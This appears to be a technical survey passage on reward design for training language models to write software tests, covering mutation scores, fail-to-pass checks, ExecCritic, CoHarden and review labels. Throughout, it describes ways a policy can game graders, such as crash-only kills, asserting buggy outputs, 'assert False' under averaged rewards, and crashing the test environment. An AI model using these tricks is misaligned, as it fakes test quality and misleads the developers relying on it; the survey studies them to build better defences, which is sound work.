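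Python data also suggest that suite size relates differently to mutation score in generated suites. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports that suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores (r = −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1), perhaps because models write longer suites for harder classes. The correlation between mutation score and line coverage was only 0.11, because nearly all the suites covered almost every line.

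Huang and colleagues justify the reward in *Ockhamareto* by citing a strong relationship between mutation score and real-fault detection, but the evidence as a whole doesn't support a relationship that strong. Zhao and colleagues' result is the most relevant to language models, but it is about comparisons between models, while GRPO compares several suites that one model wrote for one function, where the differences are smaller. The studies also didn't measure suites written by a model trained to maximize the mutation score. During training, such a model will find any way of killing mutants that the grader allows, including ways that don't help catch real bugs.

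### Equivalent mutants

*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on the study by Just and colleagues, gives a Java example of an equivalent mutant, one that behaves like the original on every input and so survives every test. In Python, the original looks like this:

```python
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

Changing `<` to `<=` affects only the case where `a` and `b` are equal, and then both lines return the same value. No algorithm can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent to the original program. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, consider equivalent mutants rare enough to leave in the total when they compute a mutation score.

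Leaving them in does little harm under GRPO. Suppose a function has 20 mutants, of which three are equivalent, and the policy writes four suites:

| Suite | Mutants killed | Score out of 20 | Score out of the 17 killable | Advantage, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.85 | 1.00 | +1.48 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.53 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −1.23 |

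Each score out of 20 is 85% of the score out of 17, so the ranking stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor, so the advantages in the last column are the same for both totals. Without that division, all four advantages shrink by 15%, so the task influences training slightly less than one without equivalent mutants.

When the reward has other terms, the total number of mutants can slightly change how test suites rank. *Ockhamareto* gives the mutation score a weight of 0.8, so one more kill adds 0.040 to the reward when there are 20 mutants and 0.047 when there are 17. A suite that kills more mutants but scores lower on another term could therefore narrowly lose with a total of 20 and win with a total of 17.

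Fixed targets are a bigger problem. If the grader rewards only scores above 0.9, even suite 1 gets no reward, although it has killed every mutant that a test can kill. All four suites then receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. No suite can earn a bonus for killing all 20 mutants either, because some mutants can't be killed by any test.

Mohsin and colleagues give such a bonus and use the hidden tests to keep it achievable. They don't require the agent's test to detect a variant of the agent's patch if that variant passes the hidden tests. This excludes every variant that behaves the same as a correct patch. It also excludes some faulty variants that the hidden tests miss, but losing a few useful mutants is better than requiring the agent to kill mutants that no test can kill. According to *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026), ACH, a test-generation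 system at Meta, has a separate step for detecting equivalent mutants.

Duplicate mutants distort the ranking more. If five of 20 mutants contain the same fault, a test that catches only that fault gains 0.25, while a test that catches four other faults gains only 0.20. Language models often write duplicate mutants. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, 13% to 14% of the mutants from two earlier methods were duplicates, compared with about 4% from their own method, SMART.

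### Kills without a check of intended behaviour

An invented function shows two ways to kill mutants with a poor test:

```python
def last_page(pages):
    if not pages:
        raise ValueError("no pages")
    return pages[len(pages) - 1]
```

If the grader counts crashes as kills, a policy can collect kills by calling functions with many inputs and never stating what they should return. Suppose `last_page` finds the last item of a list by subtracting 1 from the list's length. A mutant that changes `-` to `+` reads past the end of the list and crashes, so a test can kill it just by calling `last_page([3, 4])`, without asserting anything. The same test misses a mutant that changes `1` to `2`, which returns 3 instead of 4 without crashing.

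Mohsin and colleagues measured the effect of this loophole on an agent that writes a test for its own patch. When they counted uncaught errors as detections, as well as failed assertions, the agent's first-attempt success on 270 held-out issues fell from 43.0% to 39.6%. The share of correct patches among those its tests accepted fell from 41.7% to 33.0%.

An agent that Mohsin and colleagues trained only on whether the patch was correct also reached 39.6%. Counting crashes therefore erased the whole gain in first-attempt success over that agent. The 3.4-point difference is about nine issues, so its exact size is uncertain, but the quality of accepted patches also fell when crashes counted.

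Requiring a failed assertion is one defence. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a method for training test writers, uses another. Each test consists of an input and an expected output, and a crash counts only if the expected output is correct. The policy can then get credit for a fault that shows up as a crash, but it still has to work out the correct output.

A test can kill a mutant by checking a detail that users don't need. For example, a test might check that `last_page([])` fails with exactly the message "no pages". It passes on the reference program and kills a mutant that empties the message. But unless the specification fixes the wording, it also rejects a correct rewrite whose message is "the list is empty".

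To solve this, the grader needs other correct programs, so that it can penalize tests for rejecting them. Adding more mutants doesn't help, because they all come from the same reference program and tests should reject those that differ in behaviour that matters. In their main experiments, Mohsin and colleagues penalize false rejection once for the whole attempt, but give individual assertions extra credit based only on the faults each one detects. In a variant, they also took credit away from any assertion that rejected a correct alternative patch. The tests then accepted 84.0% of correct alternatives, up from 78.0%, and rejected slightly more wrong patches. First-attempt success barely changed, from 43.0% to 43.3%.

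If the reference program has a bug, a policy can kill mutants with tests that copy the program's wrong output. For example, a reference that computes page counts as `total // size + 1` returns three pages for 20 items at 10 per page, when the right answer is two. A test that expects three kills every mutant that returns anything else, while a test that expects two fails on the reference and earns nothing.

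Zhao and colleagues did not compute mutation scores when they gave models buggy code, because a high score in that setting can mean that the tests require the buggy behavior and will fail when someone fixes it.

The main defence is to get the expected result from a source other than the code the policy sees. In *ATGEN*, the policy receives a problem description and a faulty program, and the grader checks the expected output against a correct solution hidden from the policy. Copying the faulty program's answer gets no reward for correctness or detection. The drawback is that the policy has to work out correct answers from the description. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the right output for only 26.6% of its tests before training, and for 74.4% after training with *ATGEN*. The defence still depends on the hidden solution being correct, so that solution needs to be checked too.

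### Where the faulty programs come from

The grader can also make the faults themselves more realistic. There are four common sources:

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators | quick to produce and exactly repeatable | small edits that miss some kinds of bug |
| A language model that writes mutants | can use the meaning of the code | slow, with duplicates and code that does not compile |
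| Wrong submissions by people | real mistakes | available mainly for contest problems |
| A code generator that responds to the tests | faults get harder as the tests improve | repeated sampling, and a need for reliable tests to confirm each fault |

SMART, a method from Wang and colleagues, gives a language model similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 real fixes and has it write mutants. In one example, the original code counts the rows of a dataset and the mutant counts its columns. A programmer could easily make this mistake, but no arithmetic or relational mutation operator would produce it.

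Wang and colleagues tested SMART on 1,991 real Java bugs. They measured how often the tests that expose a real bug also detect the mutants made for it. The rate was 92.61% for SMART, compared with 57.86% and 31.99% for LLMut and LLMorpheus, two earlier methods that also use language models. They also measured how closely each mutant resembles its bug by comparing the tests that fail on each:

similarity = tests failing on both / √(tests failing on the mutant × tests failing on the bug)

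For example, if a bug makes four tests fail, a mutant makes nine fail, and three tests fail in both cases, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. SMART averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for LLMut. So even SMART's mutants tend to make a rather different set of tests fail than the real bug does.

Better mutants also seem to help in training. When Mohsin and colleagues trained with fixed operators alone, first-attempt success was 40.4%. Adding mutants from a small model raised it to 41.1%, and adding mutants from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, raised it to 43.0%.

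To test whether skill at killing mutants carries over to catching human mistakes, Huang and colleagues trained *Ockhamareto* on artificial mutants and evaluated it on CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems that includes contestants' incorrect programs. A test suite scores by rejecting those programs.

| Training | Wrong submissions rejected | Tests that pass on the reference program |
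|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 13.8% |
| GRPO with the quality score only | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| MIST-RL, reimplemented | 32.4% | 64.1% |
| Ockhamareto | 44.6% | 61.5% |

The rise from 11.6% to 44.6% is the most direct evidence that the reward improves detection of human errors, though some of it comes from writing more valid tests, as on UnLeakedTestBench. The comparison with MIST-RL is more informative about fault detection, because MIST-RL's tests were valid slightly more often than *Ockhamareto*'s but their rejection rate for wrong submissions was 12 percentage points lower. Contest programs are short and have precise specifications, so the result may not carry over to repositories.

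*ATGEN* trains a test-writing policy against an adversarial code generator, so the faults change as the policy improves. The policy writes a test for a faulty program, and a separate language model then writes several new solutions to the same problem. The trainer searches these for one that passes the policy's test but fails a set of human-written tests. That solution has a bug that the policy's test missed, so it becomes a new training example.

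Li and colleagues sampled ordinary attempts from the code generator and kept the ones that happened to evade the test. They didn't ask the generator directly for such bugs, because deliberately designed bugs might teach the policy to look for artificial patterns. The more efficient version saves computing time by looking for a new program only when the policy has caught the current bug.

The tests were evaluated on 911 faulty programs. A test succeeded if its expected output was correct and the faulty program failed it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 14.4% before training, 34.0% after reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs, and 37.0% when an adversarial generator kept changing the bugs. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward, and changing the bugs added about three percentage points.

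Changing the reward alone did not raise performance above this level. Li and colleagues tried rewarding the policy for inputs that could expose a bug, even if it gave the wrong expected output. With this reward, 62.6% of its inputs could expose a bug, but it predicted the correct output only 44.7% of the time. As a result, 30.1% of the tests were usable, about the same as with the other rewards they tried. Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases, whose correct outputs are hard to work out.

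The trained tests also helped choose between programs. With ten tests per problem, the chosen program was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for tests from UTGen, an earlier model trained on a fixed set of examples, and 38.3% for the human-expert upper bound.

*ATGEN* trains only the test writer, but two related methods also train the code generator. According to Bruches and colleagues, UTRL trains one model to write tests that catch the other's bugs, and the other to write code that passes those tests. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. CURE also trains a coder and a tester together, but uses no correct reference code. It can therefore train on problems without a known solution, but it risks rewarding both models when they misread a problem in the same way.

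### Rejection rates by source of fault

Mohsin and colleagues compared sources of faults directly by running agents' tests on a fixed collection of wrong programs. The table gives the share of these programs that the tests rejected. "Imitation" is an agent trained to copy recorded attempts, and the reinforcement learning in the last column starts from that agent.

| Source of the wrong programs | Untrained | Imitation | With reinforcement learning |
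|---|---|---|---|
| Operators used in training | 72.0% | 80.0% | 91.0% |
| Operators held out of training | 64.0% | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| Mutants from a model not used in training | 58.0% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Wrong repairs written by other systems | 51.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |

The last row is closest to practical use, because these systems were trying to fix the bug. After reinforcement learning, the rejection rate in that row is 17 points lower than for familiar operators. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the decline to the distance from the training data, but the untrained agent's rate drops by 21 points between the same rows. So natural wrong repairs seem harder to detect in general, and the decline is little evidence about whether the trained agent overfit to the training operators.

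Reinforcement learning added 11 or 12 points over imitation for every source, including natural wrong repairs. The agent still accepted 78.0% of correct alternatives (last row), so it did not achieve this by rejecting everything. This is good evidence that the skill carries over from mutants to more realistic faults. However, the training reward also counted wrong patches from the agent's other attempts at the same issue, so the result does not show the effect of training on mutants alone.

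### What zero survivors can guarantee

If a test kills every mutant it meets, it may still miss others from the same source. Suppose that it would miss a share ρ of all the mutants the source can produce. The chance that it kills M independently drawn mutants is (1 − ρ)^M. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ρ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence, which Mohsin and colleagues use:

bound on the share missed = 1 − 0.05^(1/M)

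For M = 10, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 0.259. A test that has killed ten mutants out of ten could still miss about a quarter of the mutants the source can produce. For M = 50, 0.05^(1/50) is 0.942, and the bound falls to 0.058. To bring the bound below 1%, a test must kill 299 mutants out of 299.

The calculation assumes the test stays fixed while the grader draws mutants independently from an unchanging source. Training breaks this assumption, since the agent in Mohsin and colleagues' setup sees surviving mutants and can revise its test for up to three rounds. If the revised test kills every mutant, that result partly reflects the particular mutants the agent saw.

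To check for this, Mohsin and colleagues froze the tests and then generated new mutants. With fixed operators alone, the agent had reached zero survivors on every training task, but its tests detected only 66% of the new mutants. With mutants from the strong model, it reached zero survivors on 88% of training tasks and detected 85% of the new ones. Training on the easier, fixed-operator mutants therefore produced weaker tests, though the comparison is rough because the check used 64 mutants for the fixed operators and 32 for the model.

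Even if the test is frozen and the mutants are drawn independently, the bound applies only to faults from the source that supplied the mutants. Killing 50 operator mutants gives no guarantee of how well a test will catch wrong repairs from other systems. The trained agent's tests missed 26% of those repairs.

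## Rewarding bug reproduction with the fail-to-pass check

In bug reproduction, the policy writes a test for a fault that a user ran into, rather than one that a tool or a model planted to make a mutant. It must work out from the issue what the program should have done, since the existing code does the wrong thing. Few projects have such a test when a bug report arrives, and a repair agent can use one to check its patches.

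### The four outcomes

In the fail-to-pass check, Mündler and colleagues count any error as a failure, whether from a failed assertion or a crash. Running a test before and after the reference fix gives four possible outcomes, shown here for the function `page_count`.

| Before the fix | After the fix | Example of a test | What the outcome implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | 20 items need two pages | The test detects something the fix changed, usually the reported bug |
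| fails | fails | 20 items need one page | The test is broken or expects the wrong result |
| passes | passes | 21 items need three pages | The test is valid but doesn't expose the bug |
| passes | fails | 20 items need three pages | The test demands the buggy behaviour |

Only the test in the first row is fail-to-pass. A set of tests needs at least one fail-to-pass test and no test that fails after the fix, so it can include the 21-item test alongside the 20-item test. A test that fails after the fix disqualifies the whole set, because a repair agent relying on it would reject the developers' own solution.

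Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, express the check for one submission as a product of two indicators, which a trainer can use as a reward:

reward = (1 if the test fails cleanly before the fix, otherwise 0) × (1 if it passes after the fix, otherwise 0)

A failure is clean if the test ran properly and the program's behaviour made it fail. A test that fails because of a missing dependency, a timeout or a misspelt test name earns 0. A crash can count as a clean failure if the program causes it, since many bugs are crashes.

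Multiplying the indicators gives no reward to a test that fails both before and after the fix, such as `assert False`. If the trainer averaged them instead, that test would earn 0.5 on every task, and the policy could get that reward without reading the issue.

The product gives no partial credit, so on hard issues whole groups of rollouts earn 0 and provide no training signal. Mündler and colleagues also report a graded measure called change coverage, which is the share of lines changed by the reference fix that run more often when the generated tests are added to the existing ones. A trainer could use it as partial credit, but it has the same weakness as other coverage rewards.

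### What the check misses

A test can earn the full reward by failing for a reason unrelated to the issue. Suppose the old `page_count` calls a deprecated helper, the project's test settings turn deprecation warnings into errors, and the developers remove the helper in their fix. Every test that calls `page_count` then fails before the fix. The 21-item test goes from failing to passing and earns a reward of 1, although it would also pass with a patch that removes the helper but leaves the page count wrong.

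Other tests are too strict. A test can earn a reward of 1 by requiring the exact wording of a message in the reference fix, as the `last_page` test did with "no pages", and then reject equally good patches that word the message differently. Here the policy doesn't see the reference fix, so it has to guess the wording, or recall it if the project's later code was in its training data. Each time it succeeds, the update makes such tests more likely. The same happens with a test that calls a function whose name appears only in the reference fix.

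The third weakness is that a test can cover too little. The 20-item test earns 1 but accepts the wrong patch `total // size`. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from the algebra library SymPy, which printed some formulas without the brackets their denominators needed. The reference fix widens a type check in the printing code. A wrong patch simplifies the formula before printing, which removes the problematic pattern from the example but leaves the faulty check in place. One generated test asserts only that the output differs from the known wrong string, so it accepts both patches. Another compares the exact output for two formulas and accepts only the reference fix.

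*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measures how common such loose tests are, using 1,104 fail-to-pass tests from four test generators. For each task, a language model wrote 280 variants of the reference fix, for example by hiding an error message or applying only part of the fix. The paper defines a test's laxity as the share of variants that the test accepts but the developers' tests reject. The median laxity was 20%, and about a quarter of the tests had a laxity of at least 50%. The model was given both the generated and the developers' tests and told to write patches on which they disagree, so the generated tests would probably accept ordinary wrong patches less often.

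The paper then gave each test to a repair agent and compared its success with and without the test:

| Test given to the repair agent | Cases | Solved without the test | Solved with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass, laxity below the median | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Fail-to-pass, laxity at or above the median | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Not fail-to-pass | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The whole benefit came from the stricter half of the generated tests. The gap between stricter and laxer tests was at least 5.6 percentage points wherever the dividing line was set between 5% and 50% laxity, and the stricter tests did better for each of the four generators. However, the strictness of generated tests and the correctness of repairs are both judged by the developers' tests, so part of the gap may come from generated tests that happen to resemble the developers' tests.

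This is a serious weakness when the plain reward is used for training. A strict test and a loose one both earn 1, so GRPO does not push the model toward the one that helps.

### Half of the check disappears in use

The "after" half of the check needs the reference fix. A trainer has this fix for old issues, but an agent working on a new issue does not, because it still has to find one. The agent can still check that its test fails on the buggy program. This rules out tests that pass there, which cannot reproduce the bug, but it accepts `assert False` and tests that fail because the agent misread the issue. A policy therefore has to learn during training to write tests that would also pass after a correct fix.

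Even an incomplete check can help. Mündler and colleagues took patches written by SWE-agent, an early coding agent, and kept only those that passed the agent's own tests, which had failed before the patch. This more than doubled the share of correct patches.

*SWE-Tester* (Soni, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the "before" half of the check to choose among 32 candidate tests for each issue. It discards candidates that cannot be applied to the test file or introduce errors such as a bad import, then keeps those with at least one test that fails on the buggy repository. Of these, it picks the candidate most similar to the others. Success rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from 4 to 32. However, agreement between candidates is weak evidence, since a model can misread an issue in the same way many times. Soni and colleagues note that successful tests have two to three times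 the change coverage of failed ones. They suggest ranking candidates by change coverage instead, using candidate patches in place of the missing reference fix.

### Imitating developers' tests

*SWE-Tester* trains its models by imitation, without any reward. Soni and colleagues collected 41,000 pull requests from 2,600 Python repositories, each with an issue, a fix and edits to exactly one test file. They fine-tuned five open models to reproduce the developers' test edits, using the 23,000 examples that were short enough. Many repositories had no environment for running code, so nobody verified that all the training tests fail before the fix and pass after it.

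They evaluated the models on 433 issues from SWT-Bench Verified, a part of SWT-Bench whose underlying tasks people had checked:

| Model | Edits that apply cleanly, before → after training | Issues reproduced, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0% → 84.8% | 0.2% → 6.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.9% → 91.0% | 0.9% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.4% → 85.0% | 1.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 31.0% → 85.0% | 1.4% → 11.8% |
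| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.8% → 84.8% | 9.9% → 14.1% |

Three of the models gained partly by learning the edit format. The largest model's edits applied as often before training as after, so learning the format cannot explain its gain. It also explains little of Gemma's gain. Gemma's change coverage rose from 6% to 24%, so it also learned to write tests that run the relevant code.

The success rates are still low. These models write a test without running anything first, and training by imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, gives them no feedback on which of their own tests would fail the check.

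### ExecCritic's two agents

When one agent writes a patch and a test in the same attempt, a single misreading of the issue can make both wrong. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, one agent wrote both for 433 issues. The patch was wrong for 38% of them and the test for 28%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong for 10.6% of issues, but the actual figure was 19.9%. Some of this excess would remain with two separate agents, because a confusing issue is hard for both. In another 80 cases, the test was a valid fail-to-pass test, but it also passed on the agent's wrong patch, and the agent stopped there.

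ExecCritic, the system built by Tao and colleagues, splits the work between a test agent and a repair agent. Both start from the same model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, but train separately. A harness, the program that runs the tests and controls the exchange, connects them:

1. The test agent sees only the issue and the buggy repository. It may submit up to five tests, and the harness keeps the first one that runs properly and fails on the buggy program.
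2. The repair agent writes a first patch from the issue, without any test from the test agent.
3. The harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository, runs the test and returns the output. The repair agent doesn't see the test's source and cannot change it.
4. If the test passes, the harness submits the patch immediately. If it fails, the repair agent can revise the patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if the test seems wrong.
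5. The hidden tests grade the final patch.

If no test qualifies in step 1, the first patch goes straight to the hidden tests.

The test agent also submits the exact command that runs its test and a short statement of the behaviour the test checks, with the evidence for that behaviour and the other interpretations it considered. Its instructions allow the test to require an exact message or number only when the issue, the documentation or an existing public test specifies it. This guards against overly strict tests, but the harness can check only that the statement has the required parts, not whether the agent has understood the issue.

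In one task, the documentation generator Sphinx wrongly split the parameter type `dict(str, str)` at the space after the comma. The repair agent first edited an unrelated parser. The test output showed the broken text `str) name (dict(str,)`, and after two rounds of revision the agent found and fixed the faulty parser. The final patch passed the hidden tests but still contained the unrelated edit.

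Keeping the test fixed prevents the repair agent from weakening it so that a bad patch passes. However, a wrong test also stays wrong throughout the repair, so training the test agent well is very important.

### A reward that also uses other patches

Tao and colleagues extend the fail-to-pass reward by running each test on up to eight candidate patches for the same issue. The hidden tests have already labelled each candidate correct or wrong. These labels contain errors; *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had recorded as passing.

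The grader summarises the results as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of correct patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected) / 2

Balancing matters when one kind of patch is rare. If seven of the eight candidates are wrong, a test that rejects all eight is right seven times out of eight, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. The reward then has five levels:

| Result | Reward |
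|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Valid submission that does not fail cleanly before the fix, or does not pass after it | 0 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

The table shows what eight invented candidates for the page-counting bug return at ten items per page. The first four pass the hidden tests, which cover 20, 21 and 5 items, and the others fail.

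| Candidate | 20 items | 21 items | 5 items | 0 items | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-(-total // size)` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| `math.ceil(total / size)` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| `total // size + (total % size > 0)` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| `max(1, -(-total // size))` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| `total // size` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| `(total + size) // size` | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | wrong |
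| `round(total / size)` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| `max(1, total // size)` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | wrong |

Suppose the policy submits a test that checks only the 20-item case. The test fails on the buggy program and passes with the reference fix. It also passes with all four correct patches, but it fails with only one of the four wrong ones, `(total + size) // size`. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625, so the policy gets a reward of 0.2.

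Three other tests for the same bug show the higher levels. Each checks for the reference fix's result, which is 0 pages for an empty list.

| Cases in the test | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | Balanced accuracy | Reward | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 | 0.2 | −0.35 |
| 20 and 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 20, 21 and 0 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
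| 20 and 21 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.45 |

The test with the empty list loses credit because the issue doesn't specify how many pages an empty list needs, and one correct patch returns 1. Under the plain fail-to-pass reward, all four tests would get a reward of 1, so the group would provide no training signal. Here the update reinforces the test that covers 20 and 21 items and penalizes the 20-item test most.

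Candidate patches can therefore expose all three weaknesses of the plain check, but only if the pool includes a patch that reveals the problem. For example, if one of the eight patches is correct and keeps a deprecated helper, a test that fails only because of that helper will reject it. A perfect score on so few patches is weak evidence. By the bound for surviving mutants in the previous section, a test that rejects four out of four wrong patches could still accept about half of all wrong patches from the same source.

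Two details of the grading weaken the signal further. If the candidates are all correct or all wrong, the grader sets the share for the missing kind to 0, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed 0.5 and even an ideal test earns only 0.2. A penalty for slow work also halves a positive reward if the rollout takes over eight turns more than the shortest one at the same reward level. A thorough test that would earn 1.0 can therefore drop to 0.5, the same reward as a quicker test that misjudges one of the eight patches.

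If a candidate's run breaks down for a technical reason, the trainer drops the whole rollout from the update. If the trainer counted the breakdown as a rejection, a test could earn reward on wrong candidates by crashing the test environment.

### Training the test agent

Tao and colleagues first trained the test agent to imitate 5,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They kept only attempts whose test failed cleanly on the buggy program, and did not check the tests against the reference fix. They then ran 200 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per issue, subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The training issues came from SWE-ReBench, a separate collection of GitHub tasks.

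They measured fail-to-pass success on SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked:

| Test agent | Fail-to-pass success |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 22.2% |
| After imitation | 39.6% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model it imitated | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% |

More imitation would probably not have achieved the same gain, since doubling the recorded attempts to 10,000 brought no further improvement. Reinforcement learning added 22.6 points, but it also needed the imitation stage. When it started from the untrained model, the reward stayed low and unsteady, probably because too many groups contained only failures.

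The choice of recorded attempts mattered even more. Tao and colleagues also tried imitating attempts by GPT-5.6-sol, which came without the model's written reasoning. The resulting agent reached 35.4% after imitation, only about four points lower. Reinforcement learning with the same reward then raised it by just 0.8 points, to 36.2%, compared with a gain of 22.6 points from the other starting point, so the reward alone does not explain the success. The two sets of attempts differ in both the model and the presence of reasoning, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible.

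The experiments also don't show how much the candidate patches contributed, because Tao and colleagues compare different sources of recorded attempts but don't compare the tiered reward with the plain fail-to-pass reward. Training used only Python, and the skill transferred unevenly to other languages, with success rates of 66.7% on Rust, 58.3% on C++, 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

### Training the repair agent

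The repair agent trained for 100 GRPO steps on issues that the untrained model solved less than 40% of the time. For feedback during training, the harness used one of the developers' own fail-to-pass tests, again with its source hidden. The reward depends on that test and on the full set of hidden tests:

| Final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid, or it changes a test | 0 |
| Fails the feedback test | 0.1 |
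| Passes the feedback test but not all the hidden tests | 0.2 |
| Passes everything after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes everything at the first attempt | 1.5 |

The extra 0.5 discourages the agent from submitting a careless first patch and waiting for feedback. With it, first-attempt success rose from 66.4% to 68.3%, and final success rose from 71.4% to 72.6%.

Training with generated tests as feedback gave a lower final rate, 70.9%. In that version, a correct patch earns only 0.1 if a faulty test rejects it, so training sometimes discourages correct patches.

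### What the tests did for repair

Tao and colleagues combined both versions of the repair agent with tests from different sources. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three repair runs.

| Source of the tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
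| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The developers | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The untrained agent's tests made repair worse by 3.9 points. Only tests that failed on the buggy program reached the repair agent, so checking the "before" half did not keep out the harmful ones. Training the repair agent did not prevent this, as the same tests still lowered its score by 3.7 points. It had trained with developers' tests, which gave it little incentive to learn to recognize unreliable tests.

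The two trained agents together solved 72.6%, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent solved without tests. Training the repair agent added 7.1 of those points, even without tests. The tests and the revisions they prompted added the other 4.3.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match computation between the full system and the baseline without tests. The full system uses up to 60 turns to write a test for each issue, and revision took another 13 turns on average in the 120 repair attempts that reached it. The baseline does neither step, so some of the 4.3-point difference might come from the extra computation rather than the tests. Comparing the trained and untrained test agents within the same system gives a fairer estimate of the value of test training. With the trained repair agent, that difference is 8.0 points, though the two versions may still have used different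 numbers of revisions.

The fail-to-pass rate only roughly predicted how much tests helped with repair. GPT-5.6-sol's tests passed the check 25.6 points more often than the trained agent's, but raised the repair rate by only about one point more. The trained agent may have learned to write tests that separate correct patches from wrong ones, which the fail-to-pass rate doesn't measure.

A single good test may also cover too little of a large change. With generated tests, GPT-5.6-sol improved its own repairs from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which has larger sets of hidden tests. Developers' tests raised the Pro score to 73.4%. The median task has one fail-to-pass test on Verified and three on Pro, and the generated test targets only one behaviour.

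### Hardening tests with mutants

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes CoHarden, a method that involves no training and tries to make a test stricter while the agent is working on a new issue. It has no reference fix, so it makes mutants from the agent's own patch.

The agent first writes a reproduction test and may not edit the source code, so that no patch of its own can influence the test. It then writes a patch and strengthens the test. Next, a language model writes up to 12 plausible but wrong variants of the patch, using four strategies:

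- hide the symptom
- apply only part of the fix
- add a special case for the test's input
- replace the key expression with a similar one

CoHarden runs the new test and the previous one on these variants. If the new test accepts more than 20% of the variants that the previous test rejected, CoHarden restores the original test, keeps the patch and shows the agent examples of the newly accepted variants. Otherwise, it stops once the test has changed, or after at most five rounds.

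On 433 issues, an agent using GPT-5-mini solved 69.4% with CoHarden and 61.4% when it wrote the patch and test together without hardening. Extra work explains only part of this gain, since the same agent solved 63.8% with five rounds to review and improve its work without mutants. With Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, CoHarden solved 78.7%, compared with 74.7% for the best rival method.

Removing parts of the method shows that a higher fail-to-pass rate doesn't always mean better repairs:

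| Version | Issues solved | Fail-to-pass success |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Without writing the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without either | 61.4% | 72.7% |

Hardening the tests lowered fail-to-pass success by 3.7 points but raised the share of solved issues by 8.4 points. Stricter tests mistakenly reject the reference fix more often, but they also catch more of the agent's errors. A trainer who used only the fail-to-pass reward would have preferred the version without hardening.

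The stopping rule is less strict than the name suggests, because it compares each test only with the previous one. If both tests accept the same 10 of 12 wrong variants, the new one is no looser, so CoHarden stops as long as the test's text has changed. The variants also start from a patch that may be wrong. If it is, a variant may happen to be correct, and a test that wrongly rejects it will look stricter.

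## Rewarding code review by agreement with a label

A reviewer can judge a patch just by reading it, which takes far less compute than running tests and works in projects where nobody can run them. In the simplest training exercise, the policy reads an issue and a patch, answers "correct" or "wrong", and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches a stored label.

### Where the labels come from

| Source of the label | What it captures | What it leaves out |
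|---|---|---|
| Results of hidden tests | whether the patch behaves as the tests require | untested behaviour, design, readability, most security problems |
| Developers' merge decisions | whether the project took the change, with its design and style | the reason for the decision |
| Reviewers' written comments | particular faults and requests, including design and readability | faults that the reviewer missed or didn't mention |

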